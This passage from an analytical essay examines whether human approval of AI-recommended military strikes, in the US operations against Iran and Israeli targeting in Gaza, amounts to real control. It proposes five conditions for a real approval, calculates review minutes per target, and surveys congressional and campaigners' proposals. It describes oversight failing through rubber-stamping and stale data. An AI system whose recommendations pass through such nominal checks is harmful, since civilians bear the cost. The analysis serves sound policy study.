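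One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots did make mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that height, and they had to take over when the speed sensors were blocked.

The officer who has four seconds to approve a strike is in a similar position. If the missile hits a fertiliser store, the log will contain the officer's name and the time of the approval, but it may not contain the name of whoever set the score threshold or decided that one officer should handle the whole queue. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a court may find it hard to convict a person who had none of these in any real sense.

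Kozlovski separates two meanings of responsibility. Someone is accountable if it is appropriate to blame or punish them, and answerable if they are in a position to explain and justify the decision. An officer who can only report that the screen showed 94 per cent can do little to explain or justify a strike, and is usually not an appropriate person to blame for it. For the same reason, Kozlovski says that tracing requires a named responsible person who also has suitable training and a technically feasible way to act on the responsibility.

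### Five conditions for a real approval

These accounts and the failures in Gaza and Minab suggest that an officer's approval of a strike is a real decision only if the officer has enough time, evidence independent of the recommendation, knowledge of how the system fails, authority to refuse, and a duty to answer for the decision afterwards.

An article in The Cove offers a scene to test them against. At 2.47 a.m., a coalition partner's model recommends a target to an Australian officer with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's analysts, whom the officer has never met, have spent 16 hours piecing together the target's movements. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the lawyer on the radio has 30 seconds to give advice. The officer asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, puts one question to the partner's intelligence staff, and approves the strike. It goes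 as intended. The article attributes this to luck, because the officer had to invent the procedure on the spot.

Ninety seconds could have been enough if somebody on the officer's own staff had followed the 16 hours of analysis, because the final check could then have been a quick search for anything new. Here, those ninety seconds were the officer's first and only look at the case.

The officer also put the question to the people who had built the file, so their reply could hardly count as independent evidence. The Cove's draft checklist for lawyers begins with whether the target is distinguishable as lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI". A bill from three members of the US House of Representatives would similarly require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios'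 *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

That rule would catch an error that began in the software. It might well have missed the error at the school in Minab, because the label marking the school as part of a naval base reportedly came from an ordinary intelligence database. An officer who looked there for a non-AI source would have found confirmation. It matters more that the second piece of evidence is recent and has a separate origin than that it came from a non-AI source. A new satellite image, even one retrieved by a program, would have been better evidence than an old entry typed by a person.

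The third condition requires specific knowledge. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy dropped to 30 per cent in snow. The figures are old, but an officer who knows that a model does badly in snow can decide which files to doubt, which is more useful than a general warning about AI. The Cove suggests that the operator read out the model's name, its confidence and the source of its data before each approval, and that staff flag any recently updated model.

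Such facts have to come from testing, and testing the model alone won't supply all of them. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that militaries should test the model together with its operators, its screens, the command structure and the speed of the work. A model that does acceptably on a fixed set of questions may do much worse when people have to judge thousands of its outputs, each in seconds.

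Officers must be able to refuse a strike in practice as well as on paper. The Cove ends by reminding them, "You can say no." They are more likely to believe this if refusing takes no more paperwork than approving, and if files lapse when nobody approves them in time. The article also proposes a second reviewer for strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm, but as the earlier calculation showed, this adds little if the second reviewer merely trusts the first.

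The last condition depends on records, and the Al-Rawi case showed that the US military may not know whether a strike used AI. The Pentagon has also been cutting the staff who investigate civilian harm, and an officer who expects no questions about a strike has less reason to recheck the file. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon's own inspector general found it had begun to shut down its programme for reducing civilian harm, despite a legal duty to keep it.

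### How many minutes each target gets

Time is the easiest condition to quantify. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed them, so the staffing figures below are assumptions. If 20 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have had 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes per target. Five reviewers on the same shifts would have had 3.6 minutes per target.

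The table repeats the calculation for two slower periods. In a sworn declaration from June, quoted by Just Security, a Pentagon official described Maven workflows, to which xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed, that sent munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages 500 targets a day. Over the first 38 days, the average was about 340 a day.

| Assumed reviewers, 12 hours each | 1,000 targets a day | 500 a day | 340 a day |
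|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| 20 | 14.4 minutes | 28.8 minutes | 42.4 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 144 minutes | 212 minutes |

These are averages for people who do nothing else and never take a break. They also assume one review per target. If two analysts and a lawyer from the same group of 20 had to review each file, each reviewer would have 4.8 minutes per file. A single commander who approved all 1,000 strikes without sleeping would have 86 seconds for each, almost exactly the window in The Cove's scene. In practice, commanders delegate, partly for this reason.

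The calculation leaves out the years of target development before the war, so 14.4 minutes shouldn't be treated as the total time spent on a target. A file might already have had many hours of attention by the first morning. But old work needs a fresh check, and the lack of one seems to have been the problem in Minab. A reviewer with 14 minutes could probably have opened a current image and noticed the football pitch, but one with 3.6 minutes would have had to look there first.

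Staff can also divide their time unevenly. If the five reviewers spend two minutes on each of 900 routine files, they have 18 minutes for each of the 100 doubtful ones. This is sensible, and most large organisations would do something like it. It fails when a dangerous file looks routine, as a file on a building inside a known naval base would.

Just Security reports that the first day's total was ten times what staff could process before Maven. At the old rate of about 100 targets a day, the same 20 people would have had 144 minutes for each. The Pentagon could have kept some of that time by letting the software do the searching and striking fewer than 1,000 targets. Unless it also greatly increased the number of reviewers, it chose to use nearly all of the gain to strike more targets.

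### Early decisions and late ones

An officer's approval is only the last of several decisions before an attack. The table compares six points at which people can exercise judgment.

| Point | What a person can still change | Evidence that people do change it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and civilian-harm limits | What forces may attack, and how many civilian deaths they may accept | Good. Israeli officers say their limit fell to five and later rose again. The US reportedly loosened its rules in Somalia in 2017 |
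| Score threshold | How doubtful a nomination can be and still reach the list | One Israeli officer says the army lowered it on days without targets. Nothing comparable is public for US systems |
| No-strike list | Whether forces must leave a place alone for the rest of the war | Little is public. A US analyst reportedly recorded the changes at the Minab school in 2019, but in a separate system |
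| Validation | Whether staff accept a nomination, reject it or ask for newer evidence | Weak. Staff reportedly ignored alerts about old data before the Minab strike. No military has published its rejection rate |
| Final approval | Whether and when one strike goes ahead | Weak. One Israeli officer described checks of about 20 seconds per name. Commanders must sometimes refuse, but nobody has published how often |
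| Review after the strike | The rules and data for later strikes | Some. US Central Command tightened its targeting rules after Minab, though the inquiry remains unpublished |

The early decisions affect far more people. In the invented example of 1,000 strikes in Gaza, a stricter limit on civilian deaths prevented about 85 per cent of the killing, while careful review of every name prevented about 13 per cent. The early decisions also offer the clearest evidence of people making changes, because a limit or threshold appears in the testimony of everyone who worked under it.

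When a safeguard consists of orders, its strictness depends on the person giving them, who can tighten or loosen it. Several of the documented changes made strikes easier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has publicly dismissed "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

Some military writers think the early decisions can be enough. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) imagines a commander who sets the area, the rules of engagement, the target's characteristics, the confidence threshold and when to call off an attack. The article argues that human judgment has then already shaped the mission, and that it is unclear what a final click to approve the strike would add. The click may reassure the public, but it may also "become a ritual". The person clicking may have been awake for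 18 hours and have only seconds to respond.

Philosophers and lawyers had this argument before the current AI models existed. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, one side, represented by the scholar Mark Roorda, held that following NATO's targeting procedures preserves meaningful control. On the other side, Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro insisted that a human operator must make a decision close to the time of each attack.

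Small Wars Journal is right that a click to approve a strike adds nothing without time or new evidence. But a commander who sets the limits in the morning can't account for what happens that afternoon. If the enemy empties the warehouse at noon and a family moves in at two, every condition the commander set may still appear to hold, even though the strike may no longer be lawful. A person, or at least a system, has to check again. Many new facts could make it wrong to strike a building in a town, but hardly any could make it wrong to shoot down an incoming missile over the sea.

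A late decision is therefore most useful where the facts can change and the target will still be there later. The warehouse meets both conditions, as did the school, which was in the same place every day and had pupils inside on a weekday morning. An early decision is more useful where the same choice comes up hundreds of times, such as how many deaths to accept for a junior militant. No individual officer in Gaza could have corrected that limit by spending more time on each file.

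### Commanders, witnesses and campaigners

Military officials generally answer worries about AI by pointing to the commander's responsibility. At a Senate hearing, Marks, a defence official, said any commander who deploys such systems has to comply with the law of armed conflict, as with any other weapon. Senator Mark Kelly replied that the law might not be clear on this issue and that it was up to Congress to create a framework, according to a transcript from his office.

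Marks's position has the advantage that officers can't blame the software, and commanders who know they will answer for a strike have a reason to demand good evidence. The first protocol to the Geneva Conventions also makes commanders responsible for preventing violations by their subordinates. But making commanders responsible doesn't give them the means to exercise that responsibility, since a commander can be fully responsible for 1,000 strikes and still have only 86 seconds to consider each one.

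Confidence in the arrangement also seems to exceed knowledge of it. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that there is a human in the loop during strikes. He was speaking to NOTUS for an article about the military's use of AI on Iran, headlined *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Common Dreams reported that House Democrats, in their March letter about the Minab school, had asked whether a human reviews AI output, "and at what point", and whether a person had verified the target. There is still no public answer about the school.

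On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). The session appears to have been a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can investigate but does not write laws. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

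The last of these was the ethicist Joe Chapa, whose earlier essay *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"* is a source for DiNapoli's objection to the phrase. The hearing record, as listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), includes Abraham's article on Lavender and a news report on a drone that killed three Ukrainians under AI guidance alone. The commission thus treated decision support and autonomous weapons as parts of one subject, unlike the Pentagon's directive.

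Three months earlier, on 15 June, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates had called for an immediate halt to AI in military kill chains, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards*. They argued that having a human in the loop can't prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting and risks "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed and scale. They want states to stop using AI in targeting and to disclose their current use. They want technology companies to halt decision-support systems for targeting and to refuse contracts with agencies that violate international law.

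The coalition's argument is strongest on the number of targets. Each of the five conditions can be met for ten targets a day but becomes difficult to meet for 1,000. Removing the software would force the number down whatever the commander wanted, and commanders could not easily get around that limit by calling a four-second check a review.

But a halt to AI in the kill chain would also remove useful software, such as the kind of image-comparison program that could have caught the error in Minab. It also would not have changed the orders that mattered most in Gaza, where the heavy bombing began before the army approved Lavender's list. A state that stopped on its own would have to trust its enemies to do the same, or accept slower targeting than theirs.

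Other groups ask for less. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, which would seem to allow programs that only look for mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says federal law does not clearly prohibit AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person "without real human control", and asks Congress to require a human decision.

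The House bill with the rule about non-AI sources would do roughly that. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, say it would guarantee "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop" for intentionally lethal strikes (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026)). The "or" weakens that guarantee, because an officer who has only four seconds to press a button is still a decision-maker in the loop. Meaningful oversight would therefore depend mostly on the requirement to check a separate source.

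A separate House draft would require guidelines for AI that recommends or influences decisions on the use of force, and so would cover the software used to plan strikes on Iran, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such guidelines could set a minimum review time, a maximum age for images, or a maximum number of targets per reviewer per shift. If the maximum were 24 per 12-hour shift, or one every half hour, 20 reviewers working one shift a day could approve at most 480 targets a day. A commander who wanted 1,000 would have to find 22 more reviewers or spread the reviews over more days.
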